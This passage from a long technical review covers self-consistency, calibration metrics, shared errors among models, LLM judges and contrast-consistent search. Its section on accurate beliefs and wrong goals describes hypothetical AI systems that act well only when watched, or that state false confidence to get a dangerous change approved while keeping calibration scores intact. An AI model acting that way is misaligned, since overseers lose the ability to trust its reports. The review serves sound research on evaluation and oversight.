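Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had converged used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early on a wrong consensus rarely adds an error, because taking all 50 samples would usually have led to the same wrong answer.

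### What a consistency filter achieves

The counts in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) show that consistency is a good sign, even though the paper reports that 60% of errors fall among the consistent answers.

The researchers took 800 financial questions, mostly from professional exams, and changed each in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the question, translating it or adding irrelevant text. They made three variants for each kind of change and compared the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 across them. Their consistency score is based on entropy and equals 1 when all the answers match, and they counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent.

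| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The consistent answers include 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%. They make up 89.7% of all answers, so they would include about 89.7% of the errors if consistency were unrelated to correctness. An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but discards about two right answers for each wrong one.

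Consistency is therefore informative, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. This filter is enough for someone who can tolerate errors in 6% of answers but not in 9%, but it isn't enough if the limit is 1%. A stricter threshold hardly helps, since requiring perfect consistency only lowers consistent errors from 5.24% to 5.05% of all answers. In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every variant.

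Some of that repetition is evidence of a mistake. One kind of change reversed the meaning of the question, so the right answer should have changed. A model that gives the same answer before and after the reversal must be wrong at least once, but a score that only counts matching answers rewards it.

### Why wrong answers agree

Repeated wrong answers might agree for either of two reasons. The model might tend to give one particular wrong answer to a question, so independent samples often match. Or the samples in one session might share something else, such as an oddly worded prompt, that pushes them all the same way. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes using Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

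Each run is a set of 50 samples from one model on one question, and they look at the runs in which the most common answer was wrong. For each of these, they use the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model is right and which wrong answers it favours. They then simulate 50 independent answers with those probabilities and measure how strongly the simulated answers agree. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.7, for instance, about 35 of the 50 simulated answers will match it, even though each is drawn independently.

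The simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In a second experiment, which used one fixed procedure on five open models, they reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both sets of questions. Wrong answers therefore agree mostly because the model consistently favours one answer.

The remainder for GPT-4.1 does not show that OpenAI's models behave differently. The students wrote their own prompts, so different runs could have had different favourites, and Zhang and colleagues found that allowing for differences between runs more than accounts for the remainder. They also point out that all the GPT-4.1 data came from the students and all the open-model data from the fixed procedure, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure. The analysis also does not explain where a favourite comes from, which might be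 a common misconception in the training data or just an attractive option.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing them with older models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups also differ in size and training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open model that can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers a model learns during training.

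Althoubi sampled eight answers per question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, and they are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9. The index is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3, so two wrong answers picked at random match 30% of the time.

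Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of questions), with a median increase of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.509, and the number of different answers fell from 522 to 339.

Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the questions it still gets wrong might be ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions that each mode got wrong at least twice. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and the index rose in all nine.

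When several samples are wrong, reasoning makes them more likely to be wrong in the same way. On the mathematics problems, voting still recovered about a quarter of the accuracy left to be gained, whether or not the models reasoned first. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. Agreement remained a good predictor of correctness, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 with reasoning and between 0.87 and 0.96 without it.

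Other research has linked longer reasoning to more varied answers. Althoubi cites an experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues (2025) made a model keep reasoning past its normal stopping point. Its answers became more varied and less accurate. Hägele and colleagues, whose bias–variance results were described earlier, compared longer and shorter responses to the same question and found that the longer ones varied more.

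These results are compatible because each experiment varied something different. Althoubi changed whether the model reasoned at all, Ghosal and colleagues forced it to reason for longer than usual, and Hägele and colleagues used natural differences in reasoning length. A model's answers could become more concentrated when it starts to reason and spread out again if it reasons for too long.

The collision index covers only wrong answers, while entropy and variance cover all answers. If a model gives the right answer on half its runs and one particular wrong answer on the other half, its collision index is 1, the maximum, but its entropy is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two answers.

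### When falling entropy tracks correctness

Entropy can also change while a model reasons. After each step, researchers can compute the probability of each possible final answer and see whether the model is settling on one. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) ask when a model that is settling on an answer is also getting closer to the right one.

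A reasoning step that shifts the probabilities of two answers from 50–50 to 90–10 lowers the entropy by the same amount whether the right or the wrong answer gains, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is which. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that falling entropy does not by itself imply progress towards the right answer. It becomes informative if the assumption in their title holds, which is that steps that lower the entropy also raise the probability of the right answer on average.

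They tested this condition on sixteen open models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. In base models, falling entropy did not reliably go with a higher probability of the right answer. The link was generally stronger in models trained further, either on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It also grew stronger during their own fine-tuning experiment, but could weaken again when the questions were too hard for the model.

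This is good evidence that low entropy can carry some information about whether an answer is correct. It also suggests that this happens because training on worked solutions that end in the right answer ties a model's reasoning to an external target. The weaker link between entropy and correctness on hard questions fits Ding's result for GPT-4.1, which got only about half of the GPQA questions right.

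*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a seemingly stronger result, but computing its "self-consistency" score requires the answer key. Cacioli sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and used the number of correct answers as the score. The paper reports that this score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.999. This shows that a model that got a trivia question right ten times out of ten will almost certainly get it right again.

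Self-consistency usually means the share of answers that match the most common one. This measure could do far worse than Cacioli's score on the same data. Of 2,000 questions, the model got 963 right on all ten samples and 729 wrong on all ten. Cacioli's score is 10 for each question in the first group and 0 for each question in the second. The usual score is 1 for each question in the first group, but it is also 1 for any question in the second group where the ten wrong answers match.

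Cacioli then trained the model to state high or low confidence based on how many of its answers were correct. On new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.55 to 0.77, although its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. A model trained on the same confidence labels in shuffled order scored 0.50, so the improvement came from the information in the labels. Because this training relied on an answer key, the result is not evidence that agreement alone can reveal errors.

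### Agreement between different models

When one model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a question, another model might not give that answer. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a high-agreement error, and found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of them. A second model would therefore expose most of these errors, at least if it is larger and comes from another developer.

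Other studies find that models share many errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested two models on the same 4,264 items. If the models' errors were independent, they would share about 45. The paper reports 3.54 times that number, but it counts only the 159 shared errors that were also consistent, while the expected 45 includes shared errors of every kind. The models shared 282 errors in total, so the like-for-like ratio is about 6.3.

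A high ratio does not prove that the models share a misconception, because some questions are harder than others for all models. Suppose two models never err on the easy half of a test and each err on 20% of the hard half. Each has an overall error rate of 10%, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors are instead independent within the hard half, both are wrong on 4% of that half, or 2% of the whole test. Differences in difficulty alone therefore produce a ratio of 2.

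A better test is whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 71 models that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time, but pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

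Models from the same company matched more often. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a measure that also uses the models' probabilities, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the test will count it as a shared error.

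Comparing against the random baseline also overstates the evidence for shared errors, because some wrong options attract everybody. Ding used a stricter baseline that keeps each model's overall preference for certain option letters. On GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same option 10 times out of 14 (71%), compared with 38% expected under this baseline. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 (6 out of 12) was not statistically significant.

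These figures can be reconciled with the 9.6% because they measure agreement differently. Tan and colleagues included all of one model's high-agreement errors, even those on questions the second model got right, and counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it on every sample. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and compares one answer from each. A second model can therefore catch many errors by being right, but when it is also wrong, it will often make the same error.

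Shared errors also limit voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Including weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy. But without labels, nobody would know which model was best, or which to believe on a given question.

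### One model judging another

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. In the simplest form, the judge answers each question itself and marks the other model's answer correct if the two match. When both models give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and another model on 60. Both are right on 56, and both are wrong on 16. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge wrongly approves about 10 answers, so the other model's apparent accuracy is about 66% instead of 60%. If the wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the apparent accuracy would be about 61%.

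Kim and colleagues used several models as judges and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against labelled answers.

A common precaution is to choose a judge from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. Suppose two models each decide whether to accept a set of false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

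p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4% + 5.8% = 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces the overlap to 4.2%.

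Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claims, using 15 open models and five sets of claims. They used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate judge is therefore likely to help more than one from a different family.

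They also looked at the models' written verdicts, after correcting for a tendency to answer "yes". On three of the sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. Asking about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, can reveal some of these errors without labels. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. This check proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false.

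The check can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are perfectly consistent and would look the same if the models were right. Models that rarely contradict themselves make most of their shared errors this way, so the check misses the largest share of shared errors in the models that seem most reliable.

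## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers need to know which answers were right to measure calibration, but not to measure self-consistency. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time.

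Researchers measure a model's confidence either from the probabilities it computes or from a number it writes when they ask how sure it is. They can get the written number even from commercial models whose probabilities outsiders can't see.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure of calibration in deep learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

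ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)².

Zero is the best possible value of both. Here are four systems that each answer 100 questions:

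| Confidence on every question | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 60 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A confidence-based measure gives the last three systems the same score. Calibration error and the Brier score separate them because both formulas include the outcomes. A confidently wrong system therefore scores poorly, but only when tested on questions with correct labels.

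The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, like the log loss. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the system states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the system gets the best expected score by stating q = p. Exaggerating or understating its confidence lowers that score.

### Knowing only the hit rate

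The first system in the table has no calibration error, but it could be tossing a coin and saying "50%" each time. Calibration error alone can't tell such a system from one that knows which of its answers to trust. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, we group the answers by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its share of right answers, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, and higher is better. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall share of right answers. The table compares three systems that each get 60 of 100 questions right.

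| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on all | 0.152 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.392 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.150 |

The last two systems both have zero calibration error, but only the last one helps a user decide which answers to check. The 60% system states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

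Developers can easily turn the first system into the second. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* lists several methods for adjusting a finished model's confidence. One of them, histogram binning, replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of right answers measured in that bin. Here, that means replacing every "99%" with "60%", which reduces the calibration error from 0.39 to zero but adds no information about any particular question.

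### Measurements from 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and had them state a probability for every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

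ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, because Opus 4.6 had the lower Brier score. But the two scores are equal to three decimal places. Murphy's decomposition also shows that the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a ranking by Brier score is not a ranking by calibration. The result for Flash-Lite is clearer. It was severely overconfident about the spatial questions and the words from books, and most of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%.

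The two best models did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Scale AI, which publishes the results, computes calibration error from the confidence each model states, using a root mean square that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In its February 2026 figures, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 percentage points. A model with that accuracy would get the same error by stating 96% confidence in every answer. Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and an error of 46 points, almost certainly from overconfidence, although it had been slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. Good calibration on one set of questions may therefore not carry over to a harder set.

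In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved problems from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They had the model name 100 conjectures and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. They removed problems that were already solved or were not clearly or faithfully stated, leaving 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, so if they were accurate it would have settled about 54. In three weeks it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs. Its calibration error was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem.

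The estimates still carried information. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. A forecaster who gave every problem the actual success rate of 10.3% would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.093, but those forecasts would not have helped anyone choose between the problems.

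Some of the overconfidence probably arises because the model picked the problems it was most optimistic about, and a model that does this tends to pick those whose chances of success it has overestimated. Nobody knows how accurate its estimates below 50% would have been. The 71% is also rough, since there were only nine successes.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of models' overconfidence to how researchers grade them. Plain accuracy is checked against correct answers, but it gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. A model that is 5% sure of an answer can expect 0.05 points for guessing and none for saying "I don't know", so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth gives some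 credit for expressing uncertainty, but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains mistakes.

In one example of the behaviour this encourages, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

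p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which is a slip). A model that is 60% sure should therefore say "I don't know", since answering would lose it 0.6 points on average, but a model that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 points by answering. Testing a model at several targets shows whether it changes its behaviour as it should, even if it never states a probability.

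Changes in calibration during training offer some support for this explanation. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by minimising log loss, which rewards probabilities that match actual frequencies. The pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under different grading rules, however, so they haven't shown how much of the overconfidence comes from benchmarks.

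### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did change the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence q as well and subtracted the Brier term:

reward = y − (q − y)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by stating q = p for whatever answer it gives, and by giving the answer most likely to be right.

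The reward needs both its correctness term and its Brier term. With only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule, would cause a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. Log loss has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably scaled scoring rules with a limit avoid this problem.

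They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on questions about short passages, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. The table shows the results on these questions and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
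| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward behaved much like the system that was 99% sure and 60% right. Its average calibration error matches what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, presumably because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, which was true only on the other datasets.

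The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. The Brier score shows a smaller gain in the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence in every answer would score 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from lowering the model's overall confidence to match its accuracy.

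*Beyond Binary Rewards* also shows how much calibration depends on the questions. The model's calibration error rose from 0.03 on the training task to 0.21 on the other datasets. That was still less than half the ordinary model's error, but testing only on the training task would have suggested almost no error.

Other research suggests that models have more information about their own accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of a model's internal activations gives well-calibrated estimates of accuracy. But the direction in the activations that carries this information is almost at right angles to the one that determines the model's stated confidence. Adjusting the second to match the first reduced calibration error. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training for calibration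 made stated confidence more selective, so that most of the model's errors came with low confidence. This helps people decide what to check, even if the number of errors stays the same.

### Adding a few labels to self-consistency

In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to calibrate a model with as few labels as possible. Without using labels, they first sampled 20 answers to each of about 560,000 questions and trained a model to predict, from the question alone, how consistent its answers would be. They then used 1,000 questions with known answers to train it to predict how often it would be right.

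The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates questions the model answers correctly from the rest. The last column covers a dataset of questions that require combining several facts.

| Source of the confidence | Labelled questions | AUROC, average of five datasets | AUROC, combining facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
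| Training on self-consistency | 0 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Training on correctness | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Training on both | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Training on both | about 560,000 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

On the questions that required combining facts, self-consistency was little better than chance. Adding 1,000 labels raised the AUROC to 0.82, and using over 500 times as many labels added only 0.02. On three of the other four datasets, self-consistency alone scored between 0.80 and 0.90. The combined training with 1,000 labels changed those scores by less than 0.05, raising two and lowering one. On the remaining dataset, the combined training raised the score from 0.63 to 0.84.

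This is good evidence that consistency is worth measuring. On average, combining the consistency training with the 1,000 labels worked better than using either alone. The combination also worked on five datasets that Ni and colleagues had left out of the training, with an average AUROC of 0.84, but most of the questions in those datasets came from Wikipedia, like most of the training questions. AUROC also measures only how well confidence ranks the questions, so a model with a high AUROC can still overstate every probability, as ChatGPT 5.6 did with its conjectures.

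### Errors that cancel out

Calibration error averages over answers with similar stated confidence, so overconfidence on some questions can hide underconfidence on others. Suppose a medical assistant states 80% confidence for each of 100 answers. All 50 answers about anatomy are right, and 30 of the 50 about drug interactions are right. Altogether 80 of the 100 are right, so the calibration error is zero. But a doctor who asks about drug interactions gets right answers 60% of the time, not the stated 80%.

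The error is 0.20 in each subject when computed separately. The Brier score reflects the problem indirectly. It is 0.16 for this assistant and would be 0.12 if the assistant stated 100% for anatomy and 60% for drug interactions, but nobody could tell from the 0.16 alone which subject caused the problem.

Answers with different confidence can also cancel out if they share a bin. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time. The average confidence and the share of right answers are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error, even though the more confident answers are less often right. With a single bin for all answers, only the overall averages would matter. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure partly because calibration error depends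 on the choice of bins. They also report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each kind of question, which is how they found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts, though very overconfident elsewhere.

### Labels from a flawed judge

A calibration score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and states 90% confidence in each. A judge approves 90 of them, but only 60 are true. The calibration error is zero and the Brier score is 0.09 when measured against the judge's approval, but they rise to 0.30 and 0.33 when measured against the truth.

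Training with a proper scoring rule would not correct this, because the rule rewards a model for stating the probability of whatever outcome the labels record. If the labels record a judge's approval, the model's best strategy is to state how likely the judge is to approve its answer. With the reward that Damani and colleagues use, the model also does best by giving the answer the judge is most likely to approve, so a persuasive false answer would receive a higher reward than a true but unconvincing one.

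Several of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers. Ni and colleagues also used a larger Qwen model to judge whether answers were correct. Having reference answers made the judge's task easier, but its mistakes still affect the confidence the model learns.

The written question can also differ from the intended one. ChatGPT 5.6 settled 11 of the conjectures that were open when it gave its estimates, but two of its solutions exploited the omission of conditions from the written statements. One statement allowed a constant to be zero, which left an equation with no real effect. Both solutions were correct for the problems as written, and the count fell to nine only after an audit by people who knew what mathematicians had meant to ask.

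Errors in an answer key can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If a model states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but 30% of the key is wrong, only about 63% of its answers will match the key. Its measured calibration error will be about 0.27, although its true error is zero. Some of the overconfidence reported on that benchmark may therefore come from errors in the key, at least in these two subjects.

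### Estimating error from disagreement

Calibration also underlies a method that seems to measure error without labels. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different random choices, such as the order of the training images, and counted how often each pair disagreed on new images. If both classifiers are wrong on 30% of the images, they could disagree on none of them, if they make identical errors, or on as many as 60%, if they never err on the same image. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, classifiers trained on separate data had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the images. Classifiers that shared training data and differed only in their starting weights had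 an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble, meaning the collection of all classifiers the training might produce, is calibrated. The proof is short when there are only two categories, say cats and dogs. Take all the images that a share q of the classifiers call a cat. Two classifiers picked at random disagree on such an image with probability

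q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

because either one may say "cat" while the other says "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of these images really are cats. On those, a random classifier is wrong with probability 1 − q, and on the rest it is wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, the same as the disagreement rate. This is true for every q, so it is true for all the images together. If the ensemble is not calibrated, the difference between the two rates can be no larger than its calibration error, by a definition that covers every category and not only the most likely one.

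Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the argument is circular if the goal is to avoid using labels. To know that disagreement equals error on new data, one must know that the ensemble is calibrated on that data. Checking this requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the published version of their paper, and suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resembles the training data.

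Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement on an image is 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of classifiers that choose each category. This quantity is closely related to entropy, so the relabelling argument applies to it. In one of their examples, a model gives category A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, while the right answer is A 70% of the time. The disagreement rate is 0.32, but the error rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

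Kirsch and Gal trained 25 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested their calibration on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same categories from another source. In both tests, calibration got worse as they included images on which the classifiers disagreed more, where an estimate of error matters most. Calibration was also worse overall on CINIC-10.

Disagreement was still useful, because the error rate rose almost in a straight line with it. Jiang and colleagues had also found that disagreement roughly matched the error for many pairs of training and test images in different styles, such as photographs and cartoons, though not for all. A developer can therefore reasonably use disagreement to choose which images to label first. Agreement among a language model's repeated answers calls for more caution, because in Ding's data GPT-4.1 was often wrong even when most of its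 answers agreed.

### Accurate beliefs and wrong goals

Calibration concerns a system's beliefs about facts, not its goals. Imagine a chatbot that sells extended warranties and estimates how likely each customer is to buy after a given sales pitch. Its calibration error is zero, so when it estimates 70%, 70% of customers buy. If most of those customers don't need a warranty, good calibration only helps the chatbot sell them one anyway. Young's gardener Beta, which plants native flowers only when its owner visits, would likewise benefit from well-calibrated estimates of when the owner is coming.

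The company could instead have the chatbot estimate how likely each customer is to say, a year later, that the warranty was worth buying, and compare the estimates with what customers actually say. This would be a somewhat better test, because it would measure how well the chatbot predicts what is good for its customers. But the chatbot could make these estimates perfectly and still sell warranties to people it predicts will regret buying them. To detect that, the company would have to look at what the chatbot sells and to whom.

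A system with the wrong goal may also have a reason to misstate its confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best policy only for a system that is trying to maximize its score. A software agent seeking approval for a dangerous change might say it is 99% sure the change is safe when its own estimate is 40%. Doing this often would worsen its calibration, but if it is honest in the other 999 cases out of 1,000, the one false statement can change its calibration error by at most 0.002.

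## Methods that look for truth through internal coherence

A model may contain more accurate information than its output does, for example if training rewarded it for repeating people's misconceptions or persuading a flawed judge. Some researchers therefore try to learn what a model represents as true without relying on its output. They are mainly interested in questions that people can't label, such as whether a long program contains a flaw that no reviewer would spot.

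Methods that have no labels need another way to recognise the truth, and several use coherence. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and true answers to related questions should fit together. These methods search for the answers that fit together best. But falsehoods can also fit together, so the search can settle on false answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually choose the weights with labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed how to choose them without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search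 (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
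4. Train a probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimising the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

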